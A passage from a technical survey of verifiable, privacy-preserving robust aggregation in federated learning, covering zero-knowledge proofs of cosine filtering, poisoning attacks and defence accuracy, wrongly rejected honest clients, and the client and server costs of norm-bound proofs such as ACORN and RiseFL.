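| B | (1, 2) | (0.45, 0.89) | 1.48 | 2.20 | 0.69 |
| C | (2.1, −2.1) | (0.71, −0.71) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 |

For $\tau$ = 0.5, the squared inner product has to reach 0.25 · 4.6 = 1.15. A and B pass, and C fails.

To keep its decisions hidden, the server commits to a bit for each client, which is 1 if it accepts the update and 0 if it rejects it. It then proves that one of three statements is true: the bit is 1 and both conditions hold, the bit is 0 and the first condition fails, or the bit is 0 and the second fails. To hide which one is true, the server runs a Schnorr-style proof for each statement and fakes two of them by choosing the challenge first and then computing messages that fit. The three challenges must add up to a hash of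 all the messages, so the server can choose only two of them freely and has to answer the third honestly.

**Hidden average.** The server multiplies each accepted update by its original length and each rejected one by 0, and adds up the results. Multiplying the commitments to the bits gives a commitment to the number $m$ of accepted clients. Publishing $m$ would reveal how many clients the server rejected, so the server divides in secret. For each coordinate with total $S$, it commits to a rounded average $z$ and proves that

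$$-m \le 2\,(mz - S) \le m$$

which means that $z$ is within one half of $S/m$. With a total of 301 and $m$ = 2, the values 150 and 151 pass because the middle term is −2 or 2, but 160 gives 38 and fails. The server then opens only the averages. For A and B, the result is (1.5, 1.5).

The verifier assembles the statement from all the valid submissions on the log, so the server can't omit B without invalidating the proof. Each signature covers the round, and a special signature scheme can expose a second submission by the same client. The verifier can therefore check all three of the server's claims, as long as the log is reliable and everyone knows when a round closes.

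However, the filter compares only directions, and the proofs as described put no practical limit on the updates' original lengths. If C sends (60, 60), its update passes easily because it points the same way as the sum of A's and B's updates, and the average becomes (21, 21). A single range proof per client, on the committed length, would prevent this.

### How well the filter works

Lesaignoux and colleagues tested the fixed-threshold version on handwritten characters, tweets and an artificial data set, with 20 or 30 clients per task and 10 to 40% of them malicious. They used six attacks:

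- In label flipping, attackers train on wrong labels.
- LIE shifts the attackers' average update by 1.5 standard deviations.
- STATOPT builds an update from the signs of the attackers' average, with the aim of pushing the model the wrong way.
- Attackers using Mimic all copy one honest update, which gives it too much weight.
- Min-max and Min-sum push an update as far from the others as the normal spread of updates allows.

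The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy are lost on average with each method, compared with training without attackers. None of the other methods comes with a proof. The new filter is a simplified version of FLAegis, an earlier defence by some of the same researchers.

| Method | Handwriting | Tweets | Artificial data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAegis | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
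| Provable filter | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Median | 3.9 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Krum | 3.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| Lomar | 12.4 | 6.2 | 12.6 | 10.4 |
| M3D-FL | 28.2 | 14.7 | 15.6 | 19.5 |
| SafeFL | 45.3 | 6.7 | 13.7 | 21.9 |

The provable filter was therefore about one percentage point less accurate than FLAegis. Its small lead over the median comes entirely from the handwriting task, and the median did better on the other two. Against STATOPT on tweets, with 40% malicious clients, the provable filter's accuracy fell to about 75%, compared with 79% for the median and Krum. Lomar, M3D-FL and SafeFL have poor averages because each failed badly against at least one attack.

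On handwriting data, the filter classified every client correctly under every attack except Min-sum, where its accuracy fell from 91% to 81% as the number of attackers grew. The perfect score against Mimic is odd, because a copied update has the same cosine as the original and any threshold must accept or reject both. The score makes sense only if the attackers copied an update that no honest client submitted in that round.

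All six attacks are designed to reduce general accuracy, so the results provide little evidence about backdoors. The backdoor updates in the PVBRF-ID experiments pointed in much the same direction as honest ones, so a cosine filter would probably let them through.

### What the proofs cost

Lesaignoux and colleagues built a prototype in Python that generated and checked proofs within minutes at the scale they tested. The proofs took up hundreds of megabytes. For larger settings, they estimated the times on a cloud server by counting operations.

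| Parameters | Clients | Server generates the proof | Verifier checks it | Each client proves its vector's length | Verifier checks all length proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 108 s | 9 s | 16 s | 17 s |
| 1 million | 100 | 147 s | 86 s | 156 s | 168 s |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 359 s | 84 s | 16 s | 168 s |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1,803 s | 842 s | 156 s | 1,682 s |

The 147 seconds look too low, because most of the operations counted grow in proportion to the model's size. Even so, hospitals that train one round a day could accept times of this order of magnitude. Without the optional length proofs, a client only has to make its commitments, and the server does the remaining work.

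The verifier's work is proportional to the model's size times the number of clients. If 100 hospitals share a model with a million parameters, each would need almost a minute and a half per round to check the main proof. Alternatively, they could jointly appoint an auditor to check it for them.

Precision also has a limit, because large intermediate values could wrap around. With 1,000 clients, a million parameters and a 256-bit group, the protocol can keep 24 binary digits after the point, which is more than enough for model parameters.

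### When the filter rejects an honest client

A fixed threshold has to suit the task and the stage of training. Lesaignoux and colleagues therefore also describe a variant that uses the average of the clients' cosines as the threshold. In the example, the cosines are 0.99, 0.69 and 0.47, with a mean of 0.71. The server rejects C but also rejects B, whose update is honest, so the model moves by A's update, (2, 1), instead of (1.5, 1.5).

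The inner products with $V$ add up to $\|V\|^2$, so the mean cosine is $\|V\|/n$. Client $i$ therefore passes exactly when

$$n\,\langle V, v_i\rangle \ge \|V\|^2$$

The left side is 6.35 for A, 4.45 for B and 3.00 for C, and the right side is 4.6, so B fails narrowly. C has pulled the sum towards the first coordinate, which makes A look more typical than B.

Even with no attacker, the mean threshold rejects at least one client in every round unless all the cosines are equal, because otherwise some value lies below the mean. The researchers warn that it could exclude up to half of the honest clients, and describe an extra test for whether the clients fall into two groups. They also offer a threshold that adapts by repeatedly splitting the cubed cosines into two groups. In this example, it rejects B as well.

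The third extension accepts clients by threshold, then weights each one by $1/(1 - \text{cosine})$. Suppose clients A and B both pass the fixed threshold of 0.5. If A's weight is 75 and B's is 3.2, A determines 96% of the result. An honest client can therefore lose nearly all its influence without being rejected.

Two attackers can make the filter reject an honest client. If a fourth client, D, also sends (2.1, −2.1), half the clients are malicious, which the protocol allows. The cosines are now 0.88 for A, 0.42 for B, and 0.73 for C and D. With a threshold of 0.5, the server accepts both attackers and rejects B, and it can still prove that it followed the rule.

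B might be a children's hospital in a federation of hospitals that mostly treat adults. Because its patients are different, its updates point in a different direction from the others, which may put it at a disadvantage in every round. In *Attack of the Tails*, Krum put honest clients with unusual data at the same disadvantage. A federation could choose a low threshold to protect such members, but that would also make attacks easier.

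Hiding the decisions makes this harder to notice. The protocol keeps even the rejected client from learning that the server rejected it, because attackers could use that information to find the threshold. The children's hospital could contribute for a year without finding out that its data never counted. Publishing the decisions would simplify the proofs and let members object, but it would show attackers which updates pass.

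Rejections can also expose the clients that remain. In the example, A is the only accepted client, so the published average is A's exact update, and B and C can try to reconstruct A's training data from it. The proof requires a minimum of one accepted client. Raising that minimum would protect A but would mean abandoning rounds in which too few clients pass.

### Why hiding, filtering and proving are hard to combine

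The server in this protocol can prove that it filtered the updates correctly because it has seen all of them. A prover has to know the secrets involved in a zero-knowledge proof, and a server that receives only masked vectors doesn't know them. No single client could prove the filtering either, because a filter compares each update with the others and a client knows only its own. Plain sums avoid this problem because anyone can check a total by multiplying commitments.

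Each client could instead compare its update with a public reference and prove the result, as in ByzSFL, but attackers would then know the reference too. Alternatively, several servers could each hold part of the secret and jointly compute, on protected data, all the comparisons that make medians and Krum slow to prove. Lesaignoux and colleagues deliberately did not try to hide the updates from the server because they considered all three goals too much for a single paper.

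In *PRoVeFL*, Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) attempt all three with two or more servers, at least one of which must be honest. Clients encrypt their updates so that decryption requires all the servers. Comparing encrypted data is slow, so the servers jointly generate a secret number in encrypted form, and every client multiplies its update by that number under encryption before sending it. The servers compute distances or differences under encryption, then decrypt the results. The multiplication preserves the order of the results, so the servers can rank them after decryption. Another server checks each result against commitments the clients have published, and an honest server stops the round if a check fails.

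The system supports Krum, FLTrust and the trimmed mean, which discards the largest and smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. With 200 clients and 100,000 parameters, a length limit required 0.005 GB of communication, FLTrust 0.5 GB, the trimmed mean 5.9 GB and Krum 26 GB. The Krum figure may be too low, because doubling the number of clients quadruples the number of pairs, but the reported traffic only doubled between 100 and 200 clients.

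Decrypting the scaled results also reveals information. For the trimmed mean, the servers see the difference between two clients' values for a parameter, multiplied by the common secret number. They don't learn the true size of the difference, but they can tell, for example, that the two clients differ ten times as much on one parameter as on another.

The published commitments are a bigger problem. As in zkPPFL, each client publishes $g^u$ for every parameter $u$ of its update without a random factor to hide it, so anyone who reads the commitments could recover the updates without decrypting anything. Adding a random factor would hide the updates, but the servers' checks work on the bare powers of $g$, so Kasyap and colleagues would have to replace those checks with new proofs.

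## What the proofs cost the client

Size limits are much easier to prove than training rules or policies about data, but the proof can still take a client longer than the training. Bell and colleagues measured both on a laptop. For an image classifier with 273,000 parameters, training took about 21 seconds per round and the length proof took 79. For a text model with 818,000 parameters, training took 284 seconds and the proof took 235. The proof therefore adds less time relative to training for models that need a lot of computation per parameter.

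### The published measurements

The table lists client costs for norm-bound proofs. The memory figures are each machine's total memory, because the papers don't report how much the proofs used.

| System | Machine | Parameters | Clients | Client time | Upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL, length | Cloud, 16 virtual processors, 32 GiB | 262,000 | – | 157 s | 75 MB |
| RoFL, length | Cloud, 2 virtual processors, 2 GiB | 262,000 | – | 514 s | 75 MB |
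| RoFL, largest coordinate | Cloud, 16 virtual processors, 32 GiB | 262,000 | – | 154 s | 51 MB |
| RoFL, largest coordinate | Cloud, 2 virtual processors, 2 GiB | 262,000 | – | 477 s | 51 MB |
| RoFL, random checks of coordinates | Cloud, 16 virtual processors, 32 GiB | 262,000 | – | 9 s | About 51 MB |
| ACORN-detect | Laptop, one thread, 16 GB | 262,000 | 500 | 76 s | 0.84 MB |
| ACORN-detect | Laptop, one thread, 16 GB | 1.05 million | 500 | 296 s | 3.4 MB |
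| ACORN-detect, proof generation only | Pixel 6 Pro phone | 8,192 | 500 | 8.2 s | – |
| RiseFL | Older laptop processor, one thread, 16 GB | 1 million | 100 | 79 s | 31 MB |
| Armadillo | Apple M4, one thread, 16 GB | 1,000 | Up to 5,000 | 1.1 s | 0.17 MB |
| Armadillo | Apple M4, one thread, 16 GB | 16,000 | Up to 5,000 | 15 s | 0.66 MB |
| LZKSA, proof generation only | – | CIFAR-10 model | – | 0.02 s | – |
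| PINE | Calculated | 1 million | Any | – | 8 MB |

Only the Pixel row comes from a real phone. Bell and colleagues generated proofs for 8,192 parameters on it and found it about three times slower than the laptop on average. Lycklama and colleagues used the smaller cloud machine to represent a weak client.

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the machines differ, RiseFL enforces only an approximate limit, and some rows leave out part of the client's work. Times for whole rounds are even easier to misread. For the classifier with 273,000 parameters, Lycklama and colleagues list 2,250 seconds per round with length proofs. That figure is extrapolated for a complete round, in which 48 clients shared four machines and the server checked all their proofs. Bell and colleagues list 100 seconds for the same classifier, but this is the time of a single client.

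Zhu and colleagues avoided some of these problems by running four systems on the same processor, with 100 clients and one thread. These are their results for 100,000 parameters.

| System | Client time | Traffic per client | Server time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | 1,536 s | 12.5 GB | 19 s |
| RoFL | 502 s | 36.6 MB | 8,563 s |
| ACORN | 261 s | 0.3 MB | 5,091 s |
| RiseFL | 9.3 s | 3.5 MB | 219 s |

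RiseFL's client was 28 times faster than ACORN's here. Its lead was smaller with only 1,000 parameters, at 1.6 seconds against 2.6, because RiseFL needs about a thousand range proofs however small the model is. With a million parameters, the other three systems ran out of memory.

The comparison probably understates ACORN's speed. Bell and colleagues' own measurements imply about 27 seconds for 100,000 parameters, almost ten times faster than in the rerun. Their laptop was newer and their code used special processor instructions, which might have helped RiseFL too. Comparing each team's own figures reduces RiseFL's advantage at a million parameters to a factor of about 3.7. That still matters on a phone, but a designer shouldn't expect a 28-fold advantage.

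Lu and Lu report an even larger gap for LZKSA. By their figures, it takes 0.02 seconds to prove that the largest coordinate of a CIFAR-10 model's update is within a limit, compared with 94 seconds for RoFL and 78.7 for ACORN. The ACORN figure is close to what Bell and colleagues measured for 273,000 parameters, so the CIFAR-10 model was probably about that size.

*Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026), which adopts LZKSA's proofs, points out that the encrypted update also serves as the commitment. This explains part of the saving, because the client doesn't make a separate commitment and the proofs work directly on the encryption instead of on a general circuit.

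Even so, 0.02 seconds is surprisingly short. In a lattice-based variant of Bell and colleagues' protocol, encryption alone took 0.017 seconds for 65,536 values and 0.13 seconds for a million, which suggests about 0.04 seconds for 273,000. A Schnorr-style proof begins with a commitment to random masks, which here should take about as much work as encrypting the update again. Different parameters or a faster machine could explain the difference. It would be worth timing LZKSA on a phone before planning a phone deployment around this figure.

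### Where the time and the bytes go

On Bell and colleagues' laptop, masking a million coordinates took 1.06 seconds without proofs and 296 seconds with them. Almost all of the difference comes from raising group elements to powers. Raising one element to a 253-bit exponent takes a few hundred group multiplications, each of which takes many ordinary processor operations.

A client can save much of this work by computing many powers together. According to a formula that Ma and colleagues quote for Pippenger's algorithm, a product of $m$ powers with $\sigma$-bit exponents takes about

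$$\frac{2\sigma m}{\log_2 m}$$

multiplications, plus a small fixed amount. For a million coordinates and 253-bit exponents, that is about 25 per coordinate. The method applies only when the client wants the product and not the individual powers, so it suits ACORN's single commitment to the whole update. ACORN committed to 131,000 coordinates in 1.13 seconds. RiseFL makes a separate commitment to each coordinate and took 48 seconds for a million, or about 6 seconds for 131,000.

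After the commitments, the systems differ in how the client's time is spent. Generating the proof took 285 of ACORN's 296 seconds, but only 31 of RiseFL's 79. In RoFL, range proofs take most of the client's time, so checking only a random sample of coordinates reduces it from 154 seconds to 9.

The precision of the update also affects how long the client takes. ACORN took 72 seconds for a million one-bit values, compared with 296 seconds for 16-bit values, because its main equation is about four times shorter with one-bit values. But one-bit updates would slow down learning in many tasks.

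Upload size depends mainly on how many group elements the client sends per coordinate. At 32 bytes per element, RoFL's traffic amounts to about six elements per coordinate when the proof limits the largest coordinate, and nine when it limits the update's length. RiseFL sends roughly one. ACORN sends a masked number of about three bytes per coordinate, plus a proof of only a few kilobytes in total.

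*PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2024) avoids group elements by splitting the update between two servers. The paper calculates that the length check adds 0.49% to the traffic for a million parameters, or about 39 KB on top of 8 MB. For 10,000 parameters it adds 22%, because part of the check has a fixed size. The paper also reports that the client computes 10 to 100 times faster than with an earlier two-server method.

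### A budget for one million parameters

The next table estimates the computing and upload times for one update with a million parameters under ACORN-detect and RiseFL. Both teams measured models of about this size on laptop processors, so the only extrapolation in computing time is from laptop to phone, using the average threefold slowdown that Bell and colleagues found. The phone uploads at 1 MB per second, as McMahan and colleagues assumed, and the hospital at 10 MB per second.

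The papers give no energy figures, so the battery row is an estimate based on an assumed draw of 3 watts while the phone is computing and an assumed battery capacity of 19 watt-hours, which is typical of a large phone. For ACORN, the energy used is 889 s · 3 W = 2,667 joules, or 0.74 watt-hours.

| | ACORN-detect | RiseFL |
|---|---|---|
| Measured computation on a laptop processor | 296 s | 79 s |
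| **Phone:** computation, three times as long | 15 min | 4 min |
| Phone: upload | 3 s | 31 s |
| Phone: share of the battery | 4% | 1% |
| **Hospital:** computation per round | 5 min | 1.3 min |
| Hospital: upload per round | 0.3 s | 3 s |
| Hospital: total for 100 rounds | 8.2 hours, 0.34 GB | 2.2 hours, 3.1 GB |

RiseFL's estimated phone time may be too high, because Zhu and colleagues used an older processor than the one used to calculate the factor of three. ACORN's may be slightly too low, because proof generation makes up most of its work and took 3.6 times as long on the phone as on the laptop for 8,192 parameters.

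RiseFL uploads nine times as much data but finishes sooner on any connection faster than about 42 KB per second. The choice between the two systems therefore depends less on speed than on who pays for mobile data and whether the operator can rely on the honest majority that RiseFL requires.

RoFL would be harder to justify on a phone. Multiplying its figures by four gives 34 minutes of computation on the weak cloud machine and a 300 MB upload, which would take another five minutes. With random checks, the computation might fall to about half a minute on the strong machine, but the phone would still have to upload about 200 MB.

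None of this is a serious obstacle for a hospital. It takes part in every round, so its total computation is larger than a phone's, but 8 hours spread over 100 rounds is manageable. It can also use a computer with more processors.

### Why a phone may not finish

A phone that takes part once can spare 4% of its battery, particularly if the operator selects only phones that are charging. The greater risk is that the phone drops out before it finishes. Its owner may pick it up, lose the Wi-Fi connection or open an app that needs the memory.

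Suppose a round without proofs lasts five minutes and loses 5% of its phones. If phones keep leaving at the same rate, adding ACORN's 15 minutes would raise the loss to 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. Bell and colleagues set up their measurements to tolerate a 10% loss. Adding RiseFL's four and a half minutes, which include the upload, to the same five-minute round would raise the loss to about 9%.

A phone can't prepare the proof in advance because it needs the finished update first. In RiseFL, it also has to wait for the random vectors after committing. If it disconnects while waiting, the work on its commitments is wasted.

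For small models, waiting for messages takes longer than computing. Ma and colleagues simulated rounds with 1,000 clients, a total loss of at most 10%, and models of up to 16,000 parameters. In Armadillo, the server waited about 12 seconds in each of its three exchanges, and a round took 37 to 55 seconds. In ACORN-robust, it waited 22.5 to 25.5 seconds in each of 9 to 13 exchanges, and a round took at least 203 to 341 seconds. Armadillo's clients spent longer on their proofs than ACORN-robust's would, but its rounds were still shorter because the server waited less. With a million parameters and a 15-minute proof, saving a few exchanges would matter much less.

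Memory is harder to judge because nobody has published a client's peak use, so these results don't show whether the proof would fit on an ordinary phone. Lycklama and colleagues generated RoFL proofs for 262,000 parameters on a machine with 2 GiB, which a modern phone could match. At a million parameters, RoFL, ACORN and EIFFeL all exceeded 16 GB in tests by Zhu and colleagues. The server's part of the work may have caused those failures, because Bell and colleagues completed ACORN's client work at that size on a 16 GB laptop but ran out of memory when checking proofs for models half as large.

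### The server checks everyone's proof

Each client makes one proof per round, so the server has to check hundreds. For 262,000 parameters, RoFL's server takes 19 to 20 seconds per client, mostly to check the range proofs. With 500 clients, this takes about 2.7 hours on one machine. Random checks reduce the time to 3 seconds per client, or 25 minutes in total.

ACORN's server checked the proofs of 500 clients with models of the same size in 131 seconds, or about a quarter of a second each, using one thread of a laptop. All the proofs use the same public group elements, so the server can combine them by giving each a random weight, adding up the exponents and computing the long product only once. If any proof is false, the combined equation fails except with negligible probability.

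A single invalid proof makes the combined check fail, and the server then loses time dividing the proofs into smaller groups or checking them one by one. Zhu and colleagues assumed that 10% of clients were malicious, so they left out this shortcut when they timed ACORN, which helps to explain the 5,091 seconds in their table. An attacker could submit one bad proof in every round to slow the server down, unless the operator bans clients that fail.

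RiseFL's server took 22 minutes for 100 clients and a million parameters. It spent almost half of that on values that all the clients share, so the total grows more slowly than the number of clients. With 500 clients, it would take about 68 minutes on one thread. An operator can spread this work over many processors but can't add processors to a phone, so when the clients are phones, a scheme that moves work to the server is usually better. EIFFeL moves work to the clients instead. Its server finishes in 19 seconds because every client checks everyone else's update.

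### A billion parameters or a small adapter

Client work in ACORN and RiseFL grows roughly in proportion to the number of values sent. For a billion parameters, ACORN's proof would take 3.3 days on the laptop and almost 10 days on the phone. RiseFL's would take 22 hours on the laptop and 2.8 days on the phone, with an upload of 31 GB. Both systems also use a public group element for every coordinate, which adds up to 32 GB at 32 bytes each.

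Ma and colleagues exclude large language models from Armadillo's scope because they consider federated training of such models generally impractical. Even without proofs, a phone would need more than half an hour to upload a billion 16-bit numbers.

LoRA reduces how many numbers a proof must cover, because clients send only its thin trained matrices, together called an adapter. In *FedAttr* (2026), the adapter for a language model with about 3 billion parameters has 24.1 million trainable numbers, or 0.75% of the model. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) tests two models with 7 billion parameters each. With FedSA-LoRA, one of the methods it compares, a client sends 3.21 million numbers per round for one model and 4.19 million for the other.

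None of the papers on norm-bound proofs timed a proof for an adapter, and *VeriLoRA* proves that the fine-tuning was computed correctly rather than that the update is within a size limit. The times below are estimates, scaled up from the million-parameter measurements in proportion to the number of parameters. They again treat the phone as three times slower, and they exclude training and uploading.

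| Numbers sent | ACORN, laptop | ACORN, phone | ACORN, upload | RiseFL, laptop | RiseFL, phone | RiseFL, upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.19 million | 20 min | 1 hour | 14 MB | 5.5 min | 17 min | 130 MB |
| 24.1 million | 1.9 hours | 5.7 hours | 78 MB | 32 min | 1.6 hours | 745 MB |
| 1 billion | 3.3 days | 9.8 days | 3.2 GB | 22 hours | 2.8 days | 31 GB |

An adapter makes norm-bound proofs feasible for organisations that fine-tune large models together. The federation in *FedAttr* has ten clients and trains for five rounds, so at 1.9 hours per round, ACORN proofs would take each client less than ten hours in total. The proofs would be difficult on a phone even with the smaller adapter, and the phone would first have to hold and train a model with billions of parameters.

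The adapter's size depends on the size of the model and on the adapter's rank (the width of its matrices). *FedAttr* uses rank 64, which gives an adapter of 24.1 million numbers. A task that needs less capacity could use rank 8, which would reduce the adapter to about 3 million numbers and shorten the proof by the same factor.

A short adapter update can still change the model a lot. Each large matrix changes by the product of its two thin ones, $A$ and $B$:

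$$\Delta W = AB$$

*Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (2026) notes that federated systems usually aggregate the adapter matrices $A$ and $B$ separately, so the parameters they check are not the ones that change the model. A norm bound on the adapter has the same problem. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are single numbers and a client raises both by 1. If both started at 1, their product rises from 1 to 4. If they started at 10 and 1, it rises from 10 to 22. The adapter update has the same norm in both cases, but its effect on the model is four times as large in the second.

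Proving a limit on the product of $A$ and $B$ directly would bring back many of the coordinates that the adapter was meant to avoid. It takes less work to fix $A$ and let clients train only $B$. If $A$ meets the same conditions as the matrix in RoFL's random subspace, a limit on the length of the change to $B$ also limits the change to the model. The client then proves the limit for fewer numbers, though accuracy may drop, as it did with the subspace.
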